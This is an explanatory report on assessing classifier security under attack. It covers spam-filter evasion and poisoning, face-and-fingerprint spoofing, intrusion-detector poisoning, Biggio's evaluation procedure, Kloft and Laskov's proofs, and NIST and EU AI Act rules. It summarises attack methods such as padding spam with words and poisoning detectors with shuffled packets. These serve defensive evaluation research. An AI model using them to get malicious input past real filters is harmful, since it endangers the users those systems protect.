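# Can the security of a classifier be assessed independently of its application?

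## What a security assessment measures and what would make it general

A classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that assigns an input to one of a few classes. Organisations use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate email, intrusions from ordinary network traffic, and genuine users from impostors at a fingerprint reader. In each case, someone benefits when the classifier errs and can often change its input. Adversarial machine learning studies learning methods under these conditions. Its practical problems include how to assess, before a classifier goes into service, how well it will withstand attack, and whether the same assessment method can work for both a spam filter and a fingerprint reader.

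### A spam filter and its error rates

SpamBayes, an open-source email filter, is a convenient example because *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) both explains how it works and demonstrates attacks on it. The program breaks each message into tokens, such as words, symbols and misspellings. These tokens are the message's features. The classifier uses only a record of which tokens occur and ignores everything else about the message, including word order. Researchers call the set of all such records the feature space and the set of real messages the problem space. During training, the program uses mail already labeled as spam or legitimate to give each token a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that a message containing it is spam. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of the message's tokens into a single score, treating the tokens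 as independent. Two thresholds divide the message scores into legitimate at the bottom, "unsure" in the middle and spam at the top.

The developer chooses the threshold, and every choice trades one kind of error for another. A lower threshold for spam catches more of it but also blocks more legitimate mail (false positives), while a higher one lets more spam through (false negatives). In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek compared two filters trained on about half a million Hotmail messages. They first set both to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail so that they could fairly compare how much spam each one missed.

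To estimate how often a filter will err, its developer sets aside some of the sorted mail as test data. In cross-validation, the developer divides the mail into, say, twenty parts, trains the filter on nineteen, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until each part has been used once as the test. Barreno and colleagues used cross-validation on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and found that SpamBayes correctly labelled 97 per cent of legitimate mail and 80 per cent of spam. It labelled most of the remaining spam "unsure".

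These percentages are forecasts that hold only if future mail comes from the same probability distribution, P, as the mail in the sample, a condition called stationarity. Cross-validation estimates the average error of the trained filter, f, on messages from P. An attacker, however, tailors messages to f. Barreno and colleagues model this as a game. The defender picks a learning procedure and trains it on a data set X to produce f. The attacker picks a procedure A that uses whatever the attacker knows of X and f to produce a new distribution of messages, A(X, f). The defender needs to know the average error of f on A(X, f), and collecting more mail from P does not bring the cross-validation estimate any closer to it. In a version of the game that is harder for the defender, the attacker also supplies part of X and so influences f itself.

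The gap between the two averages can be very large. An evasion attack changes an input after training so that the classifier mislabels it. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu started with one short advertisement that SpamBayes gave the highest possible spam score. They added common English words picked at random, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words. With 50 added words, SpamBayes rated 984 of the variants "unsure". With 100, it passed 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it passed all 1,000. Training the filter on the original advertisement did not change the result at 200 words.

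A poisoning attack changes or adds training data so that the classifier learns the wrong rule. Barreno and colleagues wrote emails stuffed with ordinary vocabulary and let SpamBayes train on them as spam, which raised the spam score of every word they contained. These emails made up only 1 per cent of the training mail. Using a word list from Usenet, the old network of discussion groups, reduced the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 97 to 47 per cent. Using every possible token, a worst case that no real attacker could quite produce, reduced it to 4.6 per cent. The share of spam caught rose from 80 per cent to 99 or 100, so a developer who counted only missed spam would have concluded that the filter had improved.

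Ordinary testing can fail to show which of several filters will best withstand an attack. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) trained eight spam filters, combining two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes, and the filters performed almost equally well without an attack. They then simulated an attacker who knew the weight of every word and could insert or disguise a limited number of words per message, called the attack budget. As the budget grew, the filters' performance declined at very different rates. One filter stayed ahead throughout, but each failed completely at a budget somewhere between 30 and 50 words.

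### Kinds of attack

An error rate under attack means little without knowing the attack. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a three-axis taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and kept it in their 2010 paper. Their running example in 2006 was an intrusion detector, but the axes apply equally well to a spam filter.

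The axis of influence separates causative attacks, such as poisoning, in which the attacker has some control over training, from exploratory attacks, such as evasion, in which the attacker does not influence training but manipulates the inputs or probes the trained classifier. The 2010 paper gives an example of a causative attack. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends innocent mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that records only which words occur. If the filter trains on the innocent one as legitimate mail before the campaign begins, the advertisement has a good chance of getting through. Wittel and Wu's padded advertisement is an exploratory attack because it does not change the filter.

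The axis of security violation describes the harm done. In an integrity violation, something harmful gets past the classifier, as the padded advertisement did. In an availability violation, the classifier makes so many errors that it becomes useless. The vocabulary-stuffed emails do this to SpamBayes, and the spammer may still benefit, because a user who keeps losing legitimate mail is likely to switch the filter off. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy violations to the 2006 version. In these, the attacker uses the classifier's responses to extract confidential information. For example, an outsider who works out how a filter treats certain keywords might learn something about who writes to its users and what they write about.

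An attack's specificity ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. The vocabulary attack is indiscriminate because the attacker does not care which messages are blocked. In a targeted attack, a business owner who wants a competitor to miss a particular order can send the competitor spam full of words that the order is likely to contain. Barreno and colleagues also simulated this attack, again with 1 per cent of the training mail under the attacker's control. The filter still classified 30 per cent of the target messages correctly when the attacker guessed 30 per cent of their tokens, but only 5.8 per cent when the attacker guessed half.

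The same experiments show why an assessor has to place an attack on these axes before choosing what to measure: a defence that stops an indiscriminate attack may do little against a targeted one. Barreno and his colleagues tried a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects any message that noticeably worsens its results on a set of known mail. It removed every vocabulary-stuffed email used in the indiscriminate attack. Against the targeted attack with half the tokens guessed, it raised the share of target messages classified correctly only from 5.8 to 19 per cent. They think this is probably because a targeted attack affects one future message, which may resemble nothing in the known mail, so the filter's average results on that mail hardly change.

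The scheme combines three violations, two kinds of influence and two ends of the specificity scale into twelve kinds of attack, and nothing in it refers to email. It doesn't specify how much the attacker knows or how large the attacker's budget is, and the early experiments differed most on these two points.

### Why early results did not add up

In a paper first published in 2014, Biggio and colleagues cite about twenty studies that had tested classifiers by simulating attacks. Most of the studies used a procedure built from knowledge of the specific problem, for one application, one classifier and one attack. Often the aim was only to expose a weakness nobody had noticed. This work was useful, but a designer with a different system could not reuse the method, and the results were hard to compare across studies.

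Studies have given different answers to the seemingly simple question of whether random words help a spammer. John Graham-Cumming reported at a 2004 spam conference that appending random dictionary words to a short spam did not work. Wittel and Wu tried it on SpamBayes the same year, and with 400 such words 858 of 1,000 variants passed as legitimate. No variant got through a second filter, CRM114, with either dictionary words or common words. They had trained the two filters differently, and they could not say whether the disagreement with Graham-Cumming came from the training mail or from the way the filters compute their scores. Lowd and Meek then found that random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to their Hotmail filters, perhaps because so much spam already contained them. Common words did help, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get a typical blocked message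 through, while Wittel and Wu had needed at most 200 on SpamBayes.

These experiments could all be correct. They differ in the filter, the training mail, the message under attack, the word list and the definition of success, so nobody can tell which difference matters. The terminology was also unsettled. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), a review of the conflicting tests, uses "poisoning" both for extra words in a spam message, which this report calls evasion, and for mail that skews a filter's training, which this report also calls poisoning.

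Security assessments also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. An analysis by Dalvi and colleagues had assumed perfect knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic, and in *Adversarial Learning* they studied an attacker who has to learn about the classifier by experiment. In their spam experiments, an attacker who could send test messages to the filter got half of the blocked spam through by adding 30 words. An attacker without that access needed up to 150 words and a well-chosen word list.

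What the attacker knows can even change which of two classifiers is more secure. Lowd and Meek tested a naive Bayes filter, which weighs each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and a maximum entropy filter, which is trained directly to tell the two classes apart. In the ordinary test, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam. An attacker who cannot query the filter can pick words that are frequent in some public collection of English and rare in spam. If the collection is Reuters news articles, the attacker needs about 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maximum entropy. If it is Usenet postings, the numbers are 257 and 149. Which filter is safer therefore depends on where the attacker gets the words, even when the application, the training mail and the type of attack stay the same.

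### Three things "application-independent" can mean

An assessment might be independent of its application in the sense that the *procedure* is the same everywhere. The assessors of a spam filter and a fingerprint reader would follow the same steps and answer the same questions about the attacker. Their answers and the resulting numbers would differ, and nobody would expect to compare the numbers. This kind of generality is modest, but the history of the random-word experiments suggests that even this would be useful. The contradictions would have been easier to trace if everyone had stated the attacker's knowledge and budget in the same way.

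It might also mean that the same *theorem* applies everywhere. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result of this sort by Kearns and Li. Suppose a learner must reach an error rate of at most ε, and an attacker has arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples. If β is at least ε/(1 + ε), the attacker can in general prevent the learner from succeeding. For a target error of 5 per cent, control of about 4.8 per cent of the examples is enough. The result holds for emails and network packets alike, provided that the learning problem meets the theorem's assumptions, which not every learning system does. The theorem limits what any learner could withstand, but a particular learner may be much weaker, so the result is consistent with the collapse of SpamBayes at 1 per cent. Somebody who knows the application still has to check the assumptions and estimate β.

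In the most ambitious sense, a security assessment is general if one score holds everywhere. Testing a classifier or a training method once would tell people in other applications how secure it will be for them, without their having to supply anything further. Such a score would need a common unit for attackers' budgets, and it is hard to see how many added words equal 1 per cent of the training mail or one forged fingerprint. In a weaker sense, only the ranking has to carry over, so that the method that does best on the test also does best in use. Even this needs evidence, because the ranking of Lowd and Meek's two filters reversed when the attacker changed word lists.

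Researchers have taken four positions on how to assess the security of classifiers. One is that a single general procedure is enough: describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, simulate the attack, and measure how performance falls as the attacker's budget grows. Biggio and colleagues propose a framework of this kind, whose users fill in the details for each application. Another position is to prove mathematically that no change within a stated budget can alter the classifier's output on a given input. Such a proof, called a certificate, is as valid for emails as for images, provided the real attacker stays within the budget.

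Advocates of a fixed test problem want everybody to use the same data and the same attacker, typically one who may replace an image with any other within a fixed distance of it (a norm ball). They hold that defences can be compared only if they are scored on the same problem, and that what researchers learn from it will help with others. Those who start from the application hold that an assessor must first find out who the attackers are, what they want, what they can change, and how much effort or money each change would take. If the limits on the attacker are chosen without that knowledge, they argue, the test may measure resistance to an attack that nobody would carry out and miss the ones that people do.

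## The case for one general procedure filled in for each application

Around 2005, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where filters that analyse words could not read it. Designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. The spammers then added random noise to the images to get past both. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, use this episode to illustrate a reactive arms race, in which each side acts only in response to the other. They would prefer designers to attack their own classifiers, measure the damage and devise countermeasures before deployment.

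Biggio and colleagues proposed a general procedure to replace the one-off procedures of earlier studies. The designer fills in details about the attacker, and a fixed series of steps turns those details into a test.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

The procedure assumes that the attacker is rational and will choose the available change that best serves their goal, given what they know. Once the designer has specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, the attack is the solution to an optimisation problem, so the designer does not have to guess it.

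The designer states the attacker's goal as an objective function, a quantity the attacker wants to make as large or as small as possible. Its form depends on the intended harm and on whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate, two axes of the earlier taxonomy. A spammer who doesn't care which messages get through maximises the share of spam the filter labels legitimate. Someone who wants to make the filter useless maximises its total number of errors. Someone trying to reconstruct a particular client's fingerprint from a fingerprint reader's responses minimises the number of queries needed.

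Small differences in the attacker's objective function matter. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) consider an attacker who stops as soon as the classifier's score falls below the threshold for "malicious". A designer can defeat that attack by lowering the threshold slightly, though this causes some extra false alarms. They therefore assume an attacker who pushes the score as far towards "legitimate" as the budget allows.

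Knowledge covers five things an attacker might find out about the classifier: the training data; the feature set; the learning algorithm and the kind of rule it produces; the parameters of the finished classifier, such as the weight of each word; and any feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it gives to test messages.

The designer describes the attacker's capability in four parts. The first is whether the attacker can alter the training data, the data the classifier is used on, or both. The second is whether, and by how much, the attack changes the proportions of the two classes. The third is how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which ones. The fourth is which features of those samples the attacker can change, and by how much, given the constraints of the application. For example, a malware author who edits a program has to keep it working, and some features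 cannot change unless others change with them.

Biggio and Roli condense all this into one formula. With G for the goal, θ for the attacker's knowledge and Φ for the capability, the best attack is

D* = argmax G(D′, θ), taken over all D′ in Φ(D).

Here D is the attacker's original material, such as a batch of spam, and Φ(D) is the set of versions of it that the attacker can produce. G(D′, θ) measures how well a version D′ serves the attacker's goal, as far as someone with knowledge θ can calculate. The formula covers both evasion, where the attacker submits D′ to the trained classifier, and poisoning, where the attacker adds D′ to the training data.

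The best attack is easy to calculate for a linear spam filter, which adds a constant to the weights of the words in a message and passes the message if the total is below zero. For example, a filter might have a constant of −1 and weights of 2 for "cheap", 1.5 for "pills" and −1.2 for "meeting". The message "cheap pills" then scores 2.5. An attacker who may change one word lowers the score most by disguising "cheap" as "che4p", but the message still scores 0.5 and is blocked. Disguising "pills" as well brings the score to −1, and the message gets through. In general, the attacker goes through the vocabulary from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, disguising words in the message that count towards spam and inserting missing words that count against it, until no more changes are allowed. No other set of the same number of changes would lower the score further.

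Most classifiers do not allow such a simple solution, and a designer who tests one with a makeshift attack can badly misjudge its security. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files past it, which they attributed to the classifier's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli think that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple to fool a nonlinear one. Their own group used the gradient of the classifier's score to find the small changes to the features that lower the score fastest, and evaded both nonlinear classifiers and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used this method and found that PDF detectors based on nonlinear learning were vulnerable after all.

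### Why designers should not count on secrecy

A designer can make any classifier look more secure by assuming that the attacker knows less about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters. Real attackers may well know less, but this assumption gives the designer a worst case. If the simulated attack is the best one within the budget, an attacker who knows less cannot do more damage.

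In a gray-box attack, the attacker typically knows the features and the learning algorithm but not the training data or the parameters. The attacker can work around this by collecting similar data, perhaps labeling them by querying the classifier, training a substitute on them, and designing the attack against the substitute. In the experiments that Biggio and Roli describe, samples designed this way also evaded the real classifier with high probability.

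In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's responses to queries. Biggio and Roli doubt some researchers' claim that such attacks need no real knowledge of the system. An attacker knows what the classifier is for, and therefore roughly what data its designers trained it on. The attacker must also have some idea of the features. For example, if a malware detector judges programs by what they do when they run, inserting code that never runs has no effect on its decisions.

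Security engineers have long distinguished security by obscurity, which depends on keeping details of the system secret, from security by design, which relies on as few secrets as possible. Biggio, Corona and colleagues apply this distinction to classifiers. They accept that a designer may also want to test against poorly informed attackers, but warn that relying on secrets without good reason can lead to catastrophic, unforeseen vulnerabilities. The results of such tests also hold only while the secrets are kept. Evaluators therefore often assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features.

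That rule of thumb is the same for every application, but how long a particular secret will last depends on the application. Anyone can download SpamBayes and read its code, whereas a bank can keep its fraud detector on its own servers.

### From the description to a test

To test a classifier under attack, the designer needs data that look as they would if the attack were under way. Some samples will have been through the attacker's hands and others will not. Biggio and colleagues mark the difference with a variable A, which is true (T) for a sample that the attacker has manipulated and false (F) otherwise. If X stands for a sample's features and Y for its class, the samples of a class are a mixture:

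p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A=T) p(A=T|Y) + p(X|Y, A=F) p(A=F|Y).

The factor p(A=T|Y) is the share of the class that the attacker controls. In the vocabulary attack on SpamBayes, attack emails made up 1 per cent of the training mail, and the filter trained on all of them as spam. If about half of the training mail is spam, p(A=T|spam) is about 0.02 and p(A=T|legitimate) is 0. Both are 0 in the test data, because the attacker changes nothing after training. The designer writes down one such mixture for the training data and another for the test data, with the class proportions p(Y) for each.

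As in ordinary testing, the designer assumes that samples the attacker has not touched follow the same distribution as the collected data. The distribution of manipulated samples is harder to model because there is seldom a formula for it, so the designer simulates a set of attack samples and uses it to approximate the distribution. Any technique can be used to simulate them, including the specialised methods of the earlier studies, such as those that insert words or forge fingerprints.

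An algorithm then assembles the training or test set one sample at a time. It draws a class from p(Y), say spam, and sets A to true with probability p(A=T|spam). Depending on A, it picks a random sample from either the collected spam or the simulated attack spam and adds it to the set with its label. It samples with replacement, so the same sample can appear several times. Where a formula for the distribution exists, the algorithm draws from that instead.

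The algorithm needs a variation for poisoning attacks in which the attacker designs each new sample to suit the training data, including the attack samples already added. It first draws all the labels and untouched samples, then adds the attack samples one by one. The model can also represent several kinds of manipulation at once, with a variable like A for each, or legitimate email whose content drifts over time for reasons unrelated to any attack.

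A designer who uses the procedure takes four steps for each attack scenario:

1. Describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and derive the attack strategy.
2. Translate the strategy into the distributions p(Y), p(A|Y) and p(X|Y, A) for the training and test data, simulating attack samples where necessary.
3. Split the collected data into training and test parts in the usual way, and run the algorithm on whichever part the attack affects.
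4. Train the classifier, test it, and measure its performance as in an ordinary evaluation.

A single run of the evaluation measures performance against one attacker with one budget. Biggio and Roli recommend repeating it with larger and larger budgets and plotting performance against budget as a security curve. At a budget of zero, the curve gives the result of an ordinary test. In their example of two imaginary classifiers, one is more accurate without an attack, but its curve falls faster and soon drops below the other's, so a designer who expects attacks may prefer the other. Comparing whole curves is also fairer than comparing classifiers at a single budget, which might happen to favour one of them.

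### Three trials

Biggio and colleagues tested the procedure on a spam filter, a system that recognises people by face and fingerprint, and a network intrusion detector.

The spam trial tested the eight filters that performed almost equally well until a simulated spammer began to insert and disguise words. The emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000 messages. Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 by date, trained the filters on the earlier half and tested them on the later half. Four of the filters were support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The other four used logistic regression, which fits the word weights so that the score reflects the probability of spam. For each method, the four filters had vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. Biggio and colleagues applied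 the attack worked out above for linear filters to every spam message in the test set.

Performance was measured by plotting the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked, from 0 to 10 per cent, and calculating the area under the curve. This partial AUC (area under the curve) can be at most 0.1. It suits spam filtering because users mind losing legitimate mail far more than seeing some spam, so how well a filter does while blocking a large share of legitimate mail matters little. The partial AUC of all eight filters had fallen to zero by the time 50 words were changed. Until then, logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed ahead, although the ordinary test had given a designer no reason to choose it.

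The biometric trial tested the common belief that a system that checks both face and fingerprint is harder to fool than one that checks only one of them, because an impostor would seem to need to forge both. In the trial's system, one program compares the user's face with the stored record of the person they claim to be, another compares the fingerprint, and each gives a similarity score. A fusion rule then accepts the user if this pair of scores is sufficiently more likely to come from a genuine user than from an impostor. The designer sets the threshold for how much more likely it has to be.

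The scores came from a public set covering 517 people. Each person had one genuine pair of scores and 516 impostor pairs, one for each of the other people. Biggio and colleagues used 80 per cent of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. They assumed that the impostor knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but knows nothing about the fusion rule. They also assumed that the impostor can forge either the face or the fingerprint, but not both. Making real forgeries is laborious, so they simulated perfect ones by replacing only the impostor's score for the forged trait with a genuine user's score.

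With the threshold set to accept 90 per cent of genuine users, an ordinary test gives a false acceptance rate of 0.001, or one impostor in a thousand. The rate rises to 0.10 if the impostor has a perfect copy of the face, and to about 0.70 with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The fusion rule presumably lets a very good fingerprint score outweigh a poor face score. If the scenario is realistic, an attacker needs to forge only one trait, and the combined system is no more secure than its parts.

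The intrusion detector in the last trial learns only from normal traffic and raises an alarm at anything that looks different. Normal traffic changes, so its designers have to retrain it regularly, which lets an attacker insert misleading packets into the training data. The detector describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in it. It uses a type of support vector machine whose parameter γ controls how closely the learned boundary follows individual training examples. Biggio and colleagues asked whether a designer should set γ to 0.5 or to 0.01.

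The detector was trained on 20,000 packets that a web server had received on one day and tested on 20,000 from the next day plus 205 packets from real intrusions. The simulated attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, but not the training data or the parameters. The attacker aimed to make the detector learn future intrusions as normal, and the best way is to add training packets with the same byte counts as those intrusions. These packets can be harmless, because shuffling the bytes of an intrusion packet destroys its function without changing the counts.

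Without the attack, γ = 0.5 was slightly better, again by partial AUC. Under attack, its performance dropped suddenly, and it was already the worse choice when the attacker supplied about 1 per cent of the training data, or roughly 200 packets. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the attacker's share passed 30 per cent, and even then it fell only slightly. Biggio and colleagues explain that a high γ puts a narrow peak of "normality" around every training example, including the attacker's few. With a low γ, the peaks spread out and merge, so a few outlying examples make little difference. They advise the designer to choose 0.01 despite the small loss of accuracy, unless an attacker could not realistically supply even 1 per cent of the training data.

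| Entry | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The same in all three* | | | |
| Harm | Malicious input passes | Malicious input passes | Malicious input passes |
| Legitimate samples | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered |
| How test data arise | Mixture model and sampling algorithm | Mixture model and sampling algorithm | Mixture model and sampling algorithm |
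| *Supplied by the application* | | | |
| Point of attack | Use | Use | Training |
| Attacker's knowledge | Features, weights, threshold | Client's identity, traits checked | Features, type of classifier |
| Possible changes | Insert or disguise any word | Copy one trait perfectly | Add packets with chosen byte counts |
| Budget | Number of words | One trait | Share of training data |
| Measure | Partial AUC | False acceptance rate | Partial AUC |

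The trials support the claim that one procedure can serve very different systems, and in each trial it revealed something that an ordinary test had missed. But they cover only part of the procedure's intended range. In all three, the attacker wants something malicious to pass as legitimate. None involves an attacker who wants to make the classifier useless or extract private information, although Biggio, Corona and colleagues later used the framework to describe privacy attacks on support vector machines.

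Because their budgets are in different units, the results of the three trials also cannot be compared with one another.

### What the form leaves blank

Biggio and colleagues concede in their closing discussion that their method "provides only high-level guidelines for simulating attacks" because it is not specific to an application. More detailed guidance, they write, would have to account for each application's constraints and attackers, and they left that for future work. They also describe the method as dependent on data, since its results hold for the emails or packets that the designer happened to collect. Analysing a full mathematical model of the problem and the attacker would avoid this dependence, they note, but such a model may be very hard to build for a real system.

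The trials show how much the results depend on the details filled in for each application. The false acceptance rates of 0.10 and 0.70 assume that forgeries are perfect, which Biggio and colleagues say may be too pessimistic. A forged fingerprint that scores somewhat lower than the real finger would give a lower rate, but how much lower depends on the materials and sensors, so someone has to make forgeries and measure them. At the time, the same researchers were working on more realistic models of fake traits.

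The intrusion trial altered the byte counts directly, without building any packets. The argument about shuffling justifies this, but only for that set of features. If the detector counted pairs of neighbouring bytes, shuffling would change the counts, and the attacker would have to find another way to make a harmless packet resemble a harmful one. The designer would have to notice this, because the algorithm would still produce a security curve from impossible samples.

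The spam trial has a similar gap. The attacker could insert or disguise any words up to the limit, and every change counted equally. A real spammer needs the advertisement to remain readable, and may lose more sales by disguising the name of the product than by adding an irrelevant word at the end. The form has a place for such constraints, under the features that the attacker can change, but it doesn't help the designer identify them, and the result looks just as precise if the designer leaves them out.

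These are reasons to check how the procedure has been filled in, rather than reasons to reject it. Because every evaluation lists its assumptions under the same headings, a critic can change the one that seems wrong and run the test again. For example, someone who doubts that attackers can forge fingerprints perfectly can replace the simulated scores with scores from real forgeries and keep everything else.

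### The same division in standards and law

Standards bodies and legislators have to write rules for applications they cannot list in advance, and they similarly separate what is general from what depends on the application. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference document on attacks against machine learning, NIST AI 100-2. In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues classify attacks on predictive systems, which include classifiers, by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal can be to violate availability, integrity or privacy, and the attacker's knowledge can be white-box, gray-box or black-box. Vassilev and colleagues state that this taxonomy does not depend on whether an application works with images, text, audio or network data.

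They list six capabilities. Three of them, control of training data, control of test data and the ability to query the classifier, have counterparts in the 2014 framework of Biggio and colleagues. A fourth, the label limit, concerns attackers who can add training samples but cannot choose their labels. The last two are control of the model and control of the source code. An attacker might send corrupted updates to a classifier that many parties train together, or tamper with an open-source library that the training program uses. The 2014 framework has no obvious entry for either of these two because it defined capability as control over data.

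Even a general list needs revision as people find new ways to attack. In 2014, Biggio, Corona and colleagues noted that attacks on the availability of an already trained classifier were possible in some applications, but that researchers did not consider them interesting. The NIST document has an entry for such attacks, called energy-latency attacks, in which someone who can only send queries to a neural network disrupts the service for other users.

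In the NIST document, Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendations about risk tolerance, the level of risk that an organisation or a society should accept, because this is "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases". The document is also voluntary. A company can use the document's vocabulary to describe the attackers it has considered, but cannot cite the document as evidence that its classifier is secure enough.

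The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, leaves the same question open. Its main obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, those that could significantly affect safety, fundamental rights or critical sectors. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It lists the attacks to address where appropriate: poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

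The article's list of attacks is general, but the level of protection it requires depends on the application. Technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the article sets no attack budget and no minimum performance under attack. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) notes in a list of questions for companies that use AI in hiring. A developer therefore cannot tell from the Act alone whether a classifier that withstands 30 changed words complies.

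These obligations do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and Article 15 also instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), an analysis of the Act's robustness requirements, considers the broad wording consistent with a law that has to cover all AI systems, but finds the definition of robustness and the related provisions too vague to apply without further standards. In November 2025, the standards were still being prepared, and it was unclear how detailed they would be. The analysis calls for standards that take account of context.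 A standard that set one attack budget for all high-risk systems would have no common unit in which to express it.

Others have tried to turn the article into something an assessor can check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the article's requirements with general methods such as stress testing, monitoring for changes in the data, and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. For red teaming, the assessor examines whether anyone has carried out adversarial testing. This check is sensible for any application, but a developer could pass it with a weak attack. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separately lists questions that require a contextual assessment. One of them is whether robustness testing is thorough and covers all relevant scenarios, which the designer has to settle in the first step of the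 procedure by Biggio and colleagues.

Software can take over some of the work of simulation. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source program that includes more than 50 ready-made attacks and maps its tests to the AI Act. Talluri is an independent researcher testing his own tool, so his results deserve some caution. He tested leading image classifiers using several ways of measuring the size of a change, and reports that worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points below average robustness. A developer could therefore report a reassuring or an alarming figure for the same classifier, depending on which changes they think a real attacker would make.

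## The case for proofs about a stated attack

A simulated attack that fails may only show that the tester chose a poor attack, as happened when Šrndić and Laskov first tested their PDF detector in 2013. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) argued that experiments cannot establish security at all. A random sample works well for estimating an average error rate, but security concerns everything an attacker could do, including attacks nobody has tried yet, and a sample of attacks may not include the worst one. A simulation therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, and the designer needs a proof covering every attack the threat model allows to get an upper bound.

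Kloft and Laskov are also sceptical that any analysis could be meaningful for every attack in every circumstance. They point out that general results, such as the theorem by Kearns and Li, have little connection with the learning algorithms in modern use. They conclude that a useful proof has to address a specific attack on a specific algorithm.

The method for finding such proofs is general, however. Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, first proposed it, and the 2012 paper divides it into four steps:

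1. Formalise the learning process and the attack: where the data come from, what each side wants, what the attacker knows and which data the attacker can influence.
2. State the attacker's constraints, such as a maximum share of the traffic or a false alarm rate that the attack must not exceed.
3. Find the best attack under those constraints, by proof or by numerical optimisation.
4. Bound what the attacker gains from it, for example as a probability of success or a minimum number of data points.

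Up to the last step, the designer needs much the same information for a proof as for a simulation by the procedure of Biggio and colleagues. In the last step, the designer derives a bound that holds for every attack within the constraints, instead of measuring a security curve.

### Dragging a detector off centre

Kloft and Laskov carried out these steps for a simple kind of intrusion detector. A centroid anomaly detector represents each input, such as a web request, as a point in feature space and calculates the average c of n normal points. It raises an alarm at any point further than r from c, so everything it accepts as normal lies in a ball of radius r around c. Because traffic changes over time, the detector keeps learning. It adds each new point inside the ball to the average, which moves the centre slightly, and discards points outside the ball. The radius stays fixed, since operators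 usually set it by hand.

The attacker wants to send an exploit, an input that makes a vulnerable program run harmful code, but its point A lies outside the ball. The attacker can first send harmless points that lie just inside the ball on the side facing A. The detector accepts them, and its centre shifts towards A until A is inside the ball. Kloft and Laskov assume that the detector starts with clean data, that the attacker can add points but cannot change existing ones, and that the attacker always knows exactly where the centre is. The last assumption is cautious but plausible, because anyone who can listen in on the same traffic can calculate roughly the same average.

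They measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards A, in radii. If A lies four radii from the original centre, the attacker needs a displacement of 3. The detector accepts a point only if it lies within r of the centre, so the most effective point lies exactly r away, towards A. How far this point moves the centre depends on how much past data the detector retains.

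If the detector never forgets anything, the average covers n + k points once the attacker has added k of them. The kth attack point therefore moves the centre by 1/(n + k) of a radius, and after i attack points

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n+k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n+k−1 and n+k. Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. For a detector with 1,000 initial points and a target four radii away, this is 19,086 points. A target five radii away would require about 53,600.

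However, a detector with unlimited memory adapts less and less to legitimate changes in the traffic, for the same reason that it resists the attacker. Kloft and Laskov therefore turn to detectors that base the centre on a fixed number of points, n. Under their "average-out" rule, a new point x moves the centre from c to c + (x − c)/n, as if it had replaced a point at the centre. Each attack point now moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however many have come before, so D = i/n. The attacker in the example needs only 3,000 points, and Kloft and Laskov do not consider such a detector secure.

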